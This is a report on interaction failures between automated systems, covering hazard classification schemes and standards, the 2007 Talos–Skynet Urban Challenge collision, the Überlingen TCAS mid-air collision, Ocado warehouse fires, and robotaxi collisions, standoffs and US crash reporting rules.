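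The corrective actions after the shootdown went well beyond the radio exchange, which would probably be the focus if the shootdown were recorded only as an interface hazard. GAO counted hundreds of actions, including a change that put Black Hawk flight times in the daily flight orders. Leveson adds that the helicopters received compatible radios, and that their pilots had to monitor the zone's radio frequency and use its identification code.

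### Boundary and overlap areas

Redmond's classes mostly describe how an effect gets from one system to another, while Leveson's boundary and overlap areas concern who is in control. In boundary areas, controllers of neighbouring processes may each leave a task to the other. In overlap areas, controllers of a shared process may issue conflicting commands.

The loss of a Milstar military satellite shows how a boundary problem can go unnoticed. The launch vehicle could not control its orientation properly because its software had loaded incorrect data from a tape. Investigators found that nobody had tested the software with the actual tape, because each testing group assumed another group was doing it.

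Leveson cites the researcher Faverge's suggestion that coordination problems become more likely as more levels of management separate two groups from their common manager. In Iraq, an Army base controlled the Black Hawks and an Air Force base controlled everything else in the airspace, and the first commander with authority over both was far above them. Two products from different companies may have no common manager.

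An Airbus A320 crash at Bangalore, India, shows how these classes of hazard can overlap. During the approach, the pilot switched off his flight director, which displays steering guidance, and assumed the copilot would do the same. With both off, the automatic throttle would have controlled the aircraft's speed. The copilot left his on, so the aircraft entered a different descent mode when the crew selected a lower altitude. This contributed to the crash short of the runway.

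Some cases are hard to classify as boundary or overlap. The AWACS surveillance officer thought she was responsible only for aircraft south of the 36th parallel, but the controller for the area to the north thought the officer was identifying aircraft there too. Leveson classes this as an overlap, but it left a gap in responsibility, which is more typical of a boundary. Stating what went wrong with control is more useful in a hazard record than settling on a label, because a gap needs someone to take responsibility for it, while a conflict needs a rule about which command has priority.

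### Hazard analysis under MIL-STD-882E

MIL-STD-882E includes two tasks that deal with interactions. One of these, Task 205 (system hazard analysis), covers a single system. The contractor examines how the subsystems affect each other, including the effects of timing, simultaneous events, human error and parts bought from other suppliers. The contractor must also check whether any safety measure has introduced a new hazard.

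Task 209, which the Department of Defense added in 2012, covers systems of systems. The contractor looks for hazards that exist only because the systems are combined, and traces each one to a place in the overall design, an interface, the data involved and the parties with a stake in it. Naming those parties partly addresses boundary problems, because it identifies at least one party that could take responsibility for a gap. The buyer must list the systems in the combination and can specify how far apart they are likely to be, which helps with proximity hazards. Both tasks treat people as part of the system, so they would cover the decisions of the AWACS crew and the F-15 pilots.

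The tasks are optional, however. If a contract requires the standard but names no task, only the definitions and general requirements apply. These require the contractor to analyse the system's interfaces, but not to carry out the tracing in Task 209. Neither task prescribes a classification or a method, but the buyer can name a method in the contract. Under Task 205, a contractor who is given no method, or who recommends a different one, needs approval from the government's programme manager before starting the analysis.

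The current edition is the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is MIL-STD-882E as amended by Change 1. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists the amendments, which mainly add requirements about harm to civilians in military operations. The list includes no changes to Tasks 205 and 209. A larger revision may follow. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a Pentagon working group found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would prepare a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, if the department approved one.

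The standard defines a system of systems as a set of interdependent systems that are related or connected "to provide a given capability". This definition limits the standard's use outside the military. The sprinklers and the leak detector are in the same house, but nobody connected them for a joint purpose. The same is true of two companies' driverless cars on a street. An engineer could still follow the steps of Task 209 in either case, but there would be no buyer to order the analysis and no contractor to carry it out.

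### Road-vehicle standards

Carmakers use standards that divide hazards by whether something malfunctioned. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction, including through interactions between those systems. For example, a short circuit in the radar unit might make a car brake for no reason. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the design is inadequate for the situation or people misuse it in foreseeable ways. This includes cases where the radar works properly but the car mistakes an overhead sign for an obstacle.

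The military standard has no such division. It also gives little detail on which measures suit which level of risk. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using the car standard to help supply that detail.

Suppose two driverless cars from different makers start to move into the same empty lane from opposite sides. Each detects the other and returns to its own lane. Both wait two seconds and try again, and this repeats until one reacts late and they collide. Neither car has malfunctioned, so the hazard belongs under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262.

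But each maker applies the standard to its own car and treats the other car as part of the traffic. Waiting two seconds may be safe among human drivers, whose timing varies. It becomes dangerous when both cars have the same delay, and the makers may not know each other's delays. Each could therefore analyze its own car carefully and still miss the hazard. A maker could reduce the risk by varying the delay at random, but only if someone there had thought of the problem.

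A malfunction can involve both standards. For example, a fault might make one car broadcast a false warning that it is braking hard, causing a car from another maker to brake and be hit from behind. The first maker would address the false warning under ISO 26262, and the second would address its decision to trust such warnings under ISO 21448. Each company could record only its own part of the hazard, and neither record would describe the whole accident.

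### Comparison of the schemes

The table applies each scheme to the examples above. Where no road vehicle is involved, the last column uses the distinction between malfunctions and inadequate design by analogy. The cases in the last four rows fit least well.

| Example | Redmond | Leveson | MIL-STD-882E | Road-vehicle distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with a faulty brake controller | Single-system | Neither area | Task 205 | Malfunction |
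| Lift sends a robot a wrong signal | Interface | Boundary | Task 209 | Malfunction |
| One robot's infrared light confuses another's camera | Proximity | Boundary | Task 209 | Inadequate design |
| Two aircraft receive the same airspace | Resource | Overlap | Task 209 | Either, depending on why it happened |
| Backup computer sends out a robot under repair | Reconfiguration | Overlap | Task 209, or Task 205 if it is all one system | Inadequate design |
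| Drone misreads a heading | Interoperability | Neither area clearly | Task 209 | Inadequate design |
| Leak detector cuts off the sprinklers | Both proximity and resource | Overlap | Outside the definition of a system of systems | Inadequate design of the house, though not clearly of either product |
| Two pool pumps produce chlorine gas | Proximity, but with an accident that neither pump could cause alone | Overlap | Task 205 if one contractor supplies the plant | Depends on why the water stopped circulating |
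| Black Hawk shootdown | Interface, with elements of reconfiguration | Both areas | Task 209 | Poor fit, because people made the decisions |
| Two makers' cars repeatedly enter the same lane | Resource | Overlap | Outside the definition of a system of systems | Inadequate design, but possibly in neither maker's analysis |

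## Accident investigations

To classify an interaction failure, investigators need to know what each system did and why, and few accidents leave enough data for that. A low-speed collision between two driverless cars in 2007 did, and engineers from both teams reconstructed it from the cars' logs. German investigators had similarly detailed recordings of a 2002 mid-air collision. Before that collision, a machine and an air traffic controller gave the pilots of one aircraft opposite instructions. Much less information is public about a 2021 warehouse fire that followed a collision between robots.

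### The collision of Talos and Skynet

On 3 November 2007, eleven driverless cars took part in the Urban Challenge, a race that the US military research agency DARPA held at a former air base in Victorville, California. Each car had to drive about 60 miles under California's traffic rules, among the other robots and cars driven by people. A DARPA driver followed each robot in a chase vehicle and could pause it or shut off its engine by radio. About four and a half hours into the race, MIT's Land Rover, Talos, collided with Cornell's Chevrolet Tahoe, Skynet. Both had only minor scrapes and finished the race.

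*The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008), a joint paper by the two teams, traced the collision through the software of both cars. It happened where a single lane turned onto a one-way circuit. Skynet arrived first and had trouble with the turn. DARPA had supplied the road map as a list of GPS points, which Skynet's software joined with straight edges into a polygon representing the lane. On a sharp bend, the polygon left out part of the real lane, and at this turn concrete barriers took up much of the rest. Skynet's planner accepted only paths that stayed inside the polygon and clear of obstacles. Small changes in the laser measurements of the barriers were enough to make the path seem blocked, so Skynet kept braking.

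The software in Cornell's car, Skynet, matched some measurements to the wrong object and registered an obstacle in the lane that wasn't there. Skynet made an emergency stop. The false obstacle disappeared after about two seconds, but by then the planner had classified the lane as blocked and started a recovery procedure, which relaxed more of the car's normal restrictions each time an attempt failed. Skynet first reversed towards the stop line. It then tried the turn again while ignoring small obstacles, found the path blocked again, and stopped treating the lane boundaries as limits on its path. The barriers still seemed to block the way. Cornell's engineers had ruled out a second reversal so that the car could not go back and forth forever, and Skynet waited while a timer ran.

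Meanwhile, Talos had come up behind Skynet's chase vehicle. The road had just narrowed from two lanes to one, so Talos should have queued, but its map showed the lane extending 3 m too far to the left. A routine that removed the gap between neighbouring lanes had continued past the point where the second lane ended. Talos used the extra width to pass the chase vehicle. It stopped when Skynet reversed into the space Talos was heading for, then drove up to the stop line once Skynet had moved forward again. Talos detected no traffic coming from the left, so it set off around Skynet's left side.

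Talos's software treated anything that appeared to move slower than 3.0 m/s (about 11 km/h) as a fixed object and did not predict its path. As Talos pulled out, another small change in the measurements made Skynet's path seem clear, and Skynet drove forward at about 1.5 m/s. Skynet's planner ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane polygon, even though the planner no longer kept Skynet inside that polygon. Skynet's side sensors gave only a rough position and no speed, so Skynet did not start tracking Talos as a moving vehicle until one second before the impact.

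Talos then turned right to line up with its lane on the circuit. About half a second before the collision, its planner could no longer find a safe path and switched to emergency braking. The braking plan kept the steering angle from the last good path, so Talos steered into Skynet while braking. DARPA paused Talos 0.4 seconds before the impact, too late to prevent it.

### Errors and incompatible assumptions

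The extra 3 m of lane was a plain software error that Fletcher and colleagues attribute to a gap in testing. They say the other contributing factors resulted from difficult trade-offs.

MIT chose the high threshold of 3.0 m/s because stationary objects can seem to move when a moving car sees them from new angles. Once, a patch of wall that Talos saw through a narrow gap looked like an approaching car. The threshold prevented many such false alarms, but it also hid slow-moving vehicles. Cornell handled the same noisy data by estimating which measurements belonged to which object. This let Skynet track objects individually, but a wrong match could create a phantom obstacle.

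MIT had also tried to make Talos recognise other vehicles. During a demonstration in June 2007, Talos briefly lost track of a car at an intersection. When the car reappeared, the software registered it as a new arrival, so Talos went ahead out of turn. The team then dropped vehicle recognition and classified objects only as fixed or moving. As a result, Talos treated a car that had paused in the middle of an intersection as a fixed object, like a signpost.

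Talos's design therefore assumed that a slow object would stay where it was, and Skynet's assumed that a vehicle outside its lane would not matter. Either assumption might be safe next to a cautious human driver, but Talos and Skynet each depended on the other to avoid the collision. One of DARPA's chase drivers had shown such caution earlier in the race by mounting the kerb rather than passing close in front of Skynet, even though Skynet was on pause.

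The teams had also tuned their cars to get into a new lane quickly, because a qualifying test had required them to merge ahead of heavy oncoming traffic. The one-way circuit had no oncoming traffic, but both cars still aimed for the best line into the same lane.

Correcting the lane width is the change most certain to have prevented this collision. Fletcher and colleagues state that without the extra width, Talos would have had to queue behind the chase vehicle. But the correction would not have made Talos safe near slow vehicles in general. An hour and a half earlier, Talos had collided with another robot, Caroline, in an open area where it was not following a lane. Caroline was creeping forward, and Talos's software had also classified it as a fixed object.

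A threshold below 1.5 m/s might have prevented both collisions, because Talos normally kept out of the predicted path of anything it recognised as moving. It would also have produced more phantom vehicles, and possibly more sudden stops in front of other robots. Watching for vehicles outside the polygon might not have helped Skynet much, since the sensors gave only a second's warning. DARPA could perhaps have helped by adding map points around the bend so that Skynet's polygon followed the real lane more closely, but someone would have had to notice how one team's software handled the map.

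### Other encounters in the race

Fletcher and colleagues used the race webcast and vehicle logs to list seven collisions and close calls that occurred between robots over about six hours.

| Time into race | Robots | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h 00 min | Skynet, XAV-250, Ben | Skynet overtook a stationary queue and met two oncoming robots in turn | Close call; DARPA paused robots |
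| 1 h 30 min | Ben, Knight Rider | DARPA paused Knight Rider in the lane that Ben was moving into | Close call; DARPA paused Ben |
| 2 h 00 min | Caroline, Talos | Caroline turned left across Talos's path | Close call; Talos began to brake and DARPA paused both |
| 3 h 00 min | Caroline, Talos | Talos tried to drive around Caroline as Caroline moved towards it | Collision |
| 4 h 00 min | Talos, Odin | Both stopped at an intersection and then set off together | Close call; Talos braked and swerved |
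| 4 h 30 min | Skynet, Talos | Skynet moved forward as Talos passed and turned in front of it | Collision |
| 5 h 20 min | Talos, Ben | Both stopped at an intersection, then Talos turned left as Ben set off | Close call; Ben stopped |

Talos was involved in five of the seven. In its encounters with Odin and Ben at intersections, Talos waited for the approaching car, which then stopped as well. Talos's software calculated that the stopped car would never arrive and treated the way as clear. Both cars then started at almost the same time. Human drivers often settle such cases by eye contact. DARPA's drivers could not do this with a robot, and told the organisers that they had watched the robots' front wheels instead.

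A safety measure led to the near miss between Ben and Knight Rider. DARPA's staff paused Knight Rider so that its chase vehicle, which had fallen behind, could catch up. They expected Ben to stay in the left lane and pass, but Ben had already checked that the right lane was clear and begun to move into it. Halting one vehicle created a hazard for another, as it did when robotaxis stopped in San Francisco.

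### The mid-air collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet under the control of the Swiss air traffic centre in Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the collision second by second.

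Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems likely, advises them to climb or descend. A TCAS unit sends radio queries to the transponders of other aircraft. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes and reads its altitude from the reply. Every second, it recalculates the time until the two aircraft are closest. At the altitude of these flights, it gives a warning when 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds, if it predicts that the aircraft will pass too close vertically, it issues the instruction to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory.

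The two units have to choose opposite directions, since otherwise both might tell their pilots to climb. They coordinate by exchanging messages through the transponders, and one unit has priority. According to EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004), a study for the European air traffic organisation, priority goes to the aircraft whose transponder has the lower identification number. Based on the numbers in the BFU's report, that was the Tupolev. Altitude determined the directions. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, and TCAS avoids making flight paths cross, so the Boeing received the advisory to descend and the Tupolev the advisory to climb.

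A first advisory requires a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, so two aircraft that both comply move apart at 3,000 feet per minute, or 50 feet per second. TCAS allows pilots five seconds to react, so with 35 seconds left, the aircraft have 30 seconds to move apart. They gain about 1,500 feet of separation, or slightly less because they need time to reach the required vertical speed. Simulations by EUROCONTROL specialists confirmed that the advisories at Überlingen would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them.

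The Tupolev's crew had received a different instruction seven seconds earlier. The table gives the sequence in seconds before the collision.

| Seconds left | Controller in Zurich | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly | | |
| 36 | | Crew begins to descend as TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent and the captain complies |
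| 29 | Repeats the instruction to descend | Crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | Is dealing with another aircraft | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 8 | | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 0 | | Still descending | Still descending |

By chance, the controller had chosen to descend the aircraft that TCAS was about to direct to climb. An instruction for the Boeing to descend would have agreed with both advisories. But the controller's equipment did not display TCAS advisories, and the TCAS units did not receive the controller's instructions. Only the pilots received both the advisories and the instructions, and they could tell the controller about an advisory only by radio.

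The controller did not hear the Boeing crew's report, partly because another crew was calling on a different frequency. The radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and first showed the Boeing's descent eight seconds before the collision. The controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend and considered the problem solved. In Leveson's terms, the controller's process model was out of date, and the feedback that could have corrected it came too late.

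### The conflict in the cockpit

A copilot with no official role on the Tupolev's flight pointed out twice that TCAS was advising a climb. The first time, the captain answered that the controller was "guiding us down". The BFU believed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. The controller may also have misled the crew by saying that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

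The rules gave the crew no clear priority between TCAS and air traffic control. The Tupolev's operations manual described watching for other aircraft and following air traffic control as the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The international rules left room for the pilot's own judgement. The crew's TCAS training had included theory and exercises in a parked aircraft, but no simulator sessions. Call waiting and call forwarding conflict in a similar way when both are set to handle a call to a busy line.

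Other failures had brought the aircraft close enough for TCAS to intervene. A second controller had gone to rest, leaving one person to handle two screens and two radio frequencies. Managers had tolerated this practice on quiet nights for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision alert and the main telephone lines, and the backup telephone system had a fault. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, noticed the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call Zurich. An audible alert sounded in Zurich, but nobody there noticed it.

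The BFU concluded that the controller should have told the Tupolev to descend at least a minute earlier. It named the late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS advisory as the immediate causes, and included the inconsistent TCAS rules and night staffing among the systemic causes. The accident was therefore not purely an interaction failure. However, the BFU found no technical defects in either aircraft, and the TCAS units issued their advisories as designed. The units had coordinated opposite directions for the two aircraft, but this could not protect them when the Tupolev crew followed the controller's instruction instead.

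### Changes after Überlingen

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide aviation rules, require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller contradicts it. ICAO's procedures now require this. In 2004, the BFU also called for TCAS to send its advisories to controllers automatically, which would give them the information that was missing in Zurich. It had already asked the Swiss authorities to ensure that at least two controllers were on active duty in Zurich at all times.

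A priority rule does not help when a crew breaks it, so engineers also changed the software. The version on both aircraft, TCAS II version 7, could already reverse its advisories if the first ones were not working. To limit unnecessary reversals, it did this only under strict conditions, including that the aircraft had swapped vertical positions and were more than 100 feet apart. At Überlingen, both aircraft descended at nearly the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other, so this condition was never met. The Boeing's TCAS therefore kept advising a descent even though the other aircraft was also descending.

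EUROCONTROL had developed a correction called CP112 before the accident. EUROCONTROL's simulations indicated that CP112 would have reversed the advisories at Überlingen and separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed the new advisory. But EUROCONTROL found that CP112 could improve the reversal logic in only half of the cases with this problem, because the system gives one aircraft priority based on identification numbers, regardless of which crew disregards its advisory. A revised proposal, CP112E, addressed this limitation.

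The resulting software was TCAS II version 7.1, whose logic MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) evaluated for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the new reversal logic covers a "vertical chase", in which two aircraft stay close in height because one of them manoeuvres against its advisory or has no TCAS. Version 7.1 also replaced the spoken advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The FAA says the new wording makes it clearer that pilots must reduce their rate of climb or descent.

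The change took years to reach aircraft. According to *TCAS II version 7.1*, an article in the online aviation encyclopedia SKYbrary, the FAA published its introduction to version 7.1 in February 2011, and the European Union adopted common rules on collision avoidance equipment that December. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists version 7.1 and a newer system, ACAS Xa/Xo, as the only systems that now meet the European requirement. ICAO added ACAS Xa/Xo to its standards through *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022).

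### The fire at Ocado's Erith warehouse

Ocado, a British online grocer, uses robots that travel on a grid above stacks of crates and lift out groceries for customers' orders. More than 1,000 of them worked on the grid at its warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where a fire broke out on 16 July 2021. According to the London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), about 800 staff left the building before firefighters arrived, and there were no reports of injuries. The brigade received the call at 12:42, sent 15 fire engines and about 100 firefighters, and had the fire under control at 02:17 the next morning.

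Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), published ten days after the fire, attributes it to "the collision of three bots on the grid". The day after the fire, Ocado had said only that a collision appeared to be the cause, according to Reuters. The company did not explain why it had become more certain. Early coverage also varied on the number of robots. Logistics Manager's *Three AMRs collide resulting in fire at Ocado Erith warehouse* mentions two in its own account but quotes Ocado as saying three.

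The fire brigade's notice, last updated the morning after the fire, lists the cause as under investigation, and no later official report appears to be public. Neither account explains why the robots collided or how the collision started a fire. If one robot's wheel broke and two other robots ran into it, the collision began with a component failure. If the control program sent several robots to the same square against its specification, the cause was a software error. It could also have been a coordination failure, for example if the robots were following routes based on different information about which squares were free. The fire could have started in a damaged battery or in something else on the grid.

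The case is therefore weak evidence about interaction failures, even though it involved several robots in a shared space. It suggests, however, that a collision between robots can endanger people who are not near them. Ocado ran both the robots and the warehouse, so it could investigate the whole system without publishing the results. If the robots had come from different companies, a dispute between the companies might have taught outsiders more.

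More is public about the origin of the 2019 fire at Ocado's Andover warehouse than about that of the later fire in Erith. According to Grocery Gazette's *Thousands of Ocado orders cancelled after fire*, a faulty charging unit caused a robot to catch fire at Andover, which makes the origin a component failure. The Andover fire destroyed the building, whereas the Erith fire damaged less than 1 percent of the grid. Ocado attributes the limited damage at Erith to fire protection measures, many of which it introduced after a safety review in 2019. If Ocado is right, these measures limited the harm from a fire that started differently from the one at Andover.

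### Selection

How much investigators can learn depends heavily on what the machines recorded and who was willing to share it. Fletcher and colleagues had both cars' logs, and either log alone would have been misleading. Talos's log showed a fixed object moving into the car's path, while Skynet's showed a moving vehicle appearing one second before the impact. Their account of Talos's earlier collision with Caroline relies mainly on information from Talos's side and does not explain why Caroline drove forward.

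Evidence can be lost even in aviation, which has flight recorders and a legal system for investigating accidents. The impact and fire destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer. The BFU recovered some of its data only because the Tupolev's unit had stored information about the Boeing, which specialists read from a damaged memory chip. A leak detector and a sprinkler controller in a burnt house might leave no usable record. Published investigations therefore probably over-represent aircraft and research vehicles, and accidents serious or unusual enough to attract attention.

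### Hindsight

Investigators start with an accident and work backwards, so conditions that usually cause no harm can look like obvious mistakes. Skynet's recovery procedure ran ten times during the race and led to a collision only once. Someone who reviewed the other nine runs beforehand might have found no reason to change the procedure.

Warning signs are also easier to recognise after an accident. In May 2001, the controller who would later be on duty during the Überlingen collision let two other aircraft come too close. Swiss investigators attributed this partly to an error of judgement and found that the lack of a second controller had made the situation worse. The company held a 30-minute discussion with the controller and added a distance scale to its radar screens. After Überlingen, the BFU pointed out the parallel between the two events. The earlier one had seemed isolated, and the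 company would have needed a broader review to recognise it as a sign of a staffing problem.

Investigators also have to decide how far back to trace causes. *Final Report*, a review of the BFU's investigation on the University of Glasgow's website, extended its scope and found minor inconsistencies in the English version. The BFU listed both immediate and systemic causes, which helps keep the crew's decision from appearing to be the whole explanation. But no formula determines how much weight each cause should get. In the Urban Challenge, correcting the lane width would have prevented one collision, but the 3.0 m/s threshold probably contributed to two.

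### The missing denominator

An accident rate requires a count of accidents and a measure of exposure, such as hours of operation or the number of times two machines met. The Urban Challenge comes closest to providing both. Eleven robots driving for six hours would total 66 robot-hours, but some dropped out, so the seven incidents amount to at least one for every nine and a half robot-hours. This figure comes from prototypes in a single race, and DARPA's staff may have prevented other collisions by pausing cars, so it does not indicate how often modern driverless cars collide with each other on public streets.

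The BFU did not try to estimate how often controllers contradict TCAS advisories or how many collisions TCAS has prevented. The Überlingen collision alone cannot establish either figure, nor does it show that automatic collision avoidance makes flying more dangerous. The simulations indicated that TCAS would have prevented the collision if both crews had complied with its advisories.

There is no count of how often robots collide on the grid at Erith. They may touch each other every day without starting a fire, or the collision in July 2021 may have been the first. Ocado could find out from its maintenance and movement records. Researchers can use simulated traffic and larger collections of reports, such as those on robotaxis, to compare many encounters, including ones in which nothing went wrong.

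## Reports of driverless vehicles on public streets

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, now share city streets with each other as well as with human drivers. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox have since started services, and delivery robots cross some of the same streets. Outsiders learn about encounters between these machines mainly from bystanders' videos and short company statements. Companies in the United States must also report many crashes to the government, but the reports rarely make clear whether the other vehicle was driving itself.

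### Low-speed collisions

On 27 December 2024, a Waymo robotaxi hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot at an intersection in West Hollywood, California. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) describes a video in which the robot crosses a street at night and reaches the kerb. The robot backs up a little to correct its position and starts towards the ramp, and the Waymo hits it while turning right. Waymo said that its car braked hard and was moving at 4 mph (about 6 km/h) when it touched the robot. The car had no passenger, and neither machine was damaged. They stayed locked together for a minute before they drove away.

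The Waymo car was driving itself, but Serve confirmed that a remote supervisor was controlling its robot, as is the company's practice when its robots cross intersections. Waymo said that its software had correctly recognised the robot as an inanimate object. Its cars are more cautious around pedestrians, so a person in the same place might have received more room. Waymo also said that the robot had paused at the kerb before moving into the turning lane. In the 2007 Urban Challenge, MIT's car mistook slow robots for fixed objects, but Waymo did not say in its statement what its software expected this robot to do. The person who posted the video said that the robot had run a red light, which would point to a mistake on Serve's side, but the footage is unclear.

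A year later, two Waymos touched while turning around in a San Francisco dead end. CarExpert's *Video shows why robotaxis won't be replacing regular drivers anytime soon* dates the incident to 6 December, and Landymore's *Two Self-Driving Waymos Just Crashed Into Each Other, Trapping a Third Waymo* places it at Kearny and Vallejo streets in North Beach. Waymo described "minor contact" during multi-point turns and gave no speed. One car ended up sideways across the street with its bumper against the other's, and a third Waymo stopped behind them. The cars blocked the street until a man who appeared to be a Waymo employee got into the sideways car and reversed it manually.

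A multi-point turn takes up the full width of a narrow street, so two cars cannot safely make one in the same place at the same time. In Redmond's classification, this is a resource conflict. Landymore suggests that a recent software change that made Waymos drive more aggressively was already having an effect, but offers no evidence that it contributed to this collision.

*Waymo crashes into a Waymo in a Phoenix parking lot* (Juurikas, 2025) describes a collision at Phoenix airport on 30 July 2025. It relies on a Reddit video of one Waymo running into another, reportedly with no passengers in either, and gives no speed or statement from Waymo. Juurikas found the collision surprising because Waymos regularly share depots. This suggests that their laser sensors do not usually interfere with each other at close range, but it does not rule out such interference.

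### Standoffs

In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab blocking each other. The Chinese news article *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, where the Waymo and the Zoox had met head-on. According to the person who filmed it, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab reversed to make room, but repeated attempts failed to clear the way. The article does not mention a collision or explain how the standoff ended.

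Engineers call it a deadlock when each party waits for another and none can proceed. The situation in Austin had the same effect, although it was not strictly a deadlock because the cars were still moving.

凤凰网 attributes the standoff to a lack of communication between the companies' cars. Each car relies on its own sensors and software and has no substitute for the eye contact that human drivers make. In *First Robotaxi Triell*, a blog post about the same video, Herger (2026) adds that robotaxis learned to cope with erratic human drivers and now meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in different ways.

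Waymos also get stuck with each other, so different software cannot be the whole explanation. Miami New Times describes a video of two Waymos stopped at an intersection in Miami Beach while traffic built up behind them. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes a similar case from November 2024. Two Waymos were stuck behind a delivery van. A third had stopped while trying to pass the van from the other direction, with a fourth behind it. Banafa, an AI expert quoted in the article, says that each car acts independently to stay safe, and that too much caution in a tight space can lead to indecision or minor bumps.

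A queue makes a standoff harder to resolve because it takes away the space to reverse. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a case from early November 2026. The Cybercab's passenger wrote that a Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, just as a second Waymo came up behind. If the passenger was right, the first Waymo's driving error started the standoff, and the second Waymo, which had done nothing wrong, kept the Cybercab from reversing.

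Some blockages involving several robotaxis may not be interaction failures. Motor1 reports that, in a video posted in May 2026, a woman filmed herself behind two stationary Waymos through ten green lights. The rear Waymo may have been waiting for the front one, in which case the front car alone caused the delay.

These accounts are poor evidence of how often standoffs happen. People film robotaxis that get stuck, but have little reason to film two that pass each other without trouble. The companies probably know more, at least about standoffs where a remote operator has to help.

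### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and left Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) explains that the cars request remote guidance when they encounter a traffic light that is not working. With signals out across a whole section of the city, the requests quickly overwhelmed the remote operators. The cars had not blocked each other in the way they had in Austin.

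This still counts as an interaction failure, because the cars affected each other through the limited number of operators. Operators could easily have handled a request from one car at one broken signal, but when many cars sent requests at once, each request could delay the response to the others. Redmond would class this as a resource shortage. But Waymo ran both the cars and the remote service. If they count as one system, the shortage was a gap in that system's design, like the missing requirement in the overheated reactor.

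Allison Drutchas, a Waymo attorney, said that the usual safeguard had been counterproductive. She concluded that a car should sometimes treat the intersection as a four-way stop and proceed without an operator's answer. That would reduce the operators' workload, but two robotaxis that arrived together would have to determine which went first without an operator's help.

Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, reports that a glitch affected more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis in China on 31 March 2026. If one fault disabled all of them, the cars failed together without affecting each other. The same fault would have stopped a single Baidu car on an otherwise empty road, whereas the shortage in San Francisco required many cars.

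### The Phoenix crash of November 2026

The most serious of these crashes involved two robotaxis but was not an interaction failure. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* summarises four local news reports of the crash. At about 11:15 a.m. on 16 November 2026, two Waymos were stopped at an intersection on Van Buren Street in Phoenix when an oncoming SUV hit one of them. According to Waymo, the impact pushed that car into the next lane, where it struck the second Waymo. The first Waymo also hit the vehicle behind it.

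Three people went to hospital. The SUV's driver had life-threatening injuries, and a person from one of the Waymos had less serious injuries. Police said speed may have contributed, but had no estimate of how fast the SUV was going.

One way to test for an interaction failure is to imagine a human driver in place of one of the robotaxis. In Phoenix, a human driver would have made no difference, because any car in the second Waymo's position would have been in the way. In the San Francisco dead end, a human driver might well have waited for the other car to finish turning. A search for crashes involving two automated vehicles would find both cases, so someone would still have to read the details to tell them apart.

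### The US reporting order

The main national record of robotaxi crashes in the United States comes from the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), first issued in 2021. The order requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Its main purpose is to help NHTSA find safety defects.

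The order originally covered any physical contact, so companies reported very minor events, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. NHTSA's narrower rules took effect on 16 June 2025. According to Waymo's data release notes (Waymo, 2025), companies must now report a crash without injuries if it causes more than $1,000 of damage. Below that amount, a company must still report a crash if only one vehicle was involved or if its own vehicle struck another vehicle or object.

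The rule treats the two sides of a minor crash differently. Suppose a Zoox taxi reverses into a stationary Waymo and causes $600 of damage. Zoox must report the crash, but Waymo does not have to. If a human driver had reversed into the Waymo instead, there would be no report. Waymo points out that minor crashes reported under the new rules therefore cannot be compared with human crash rates.

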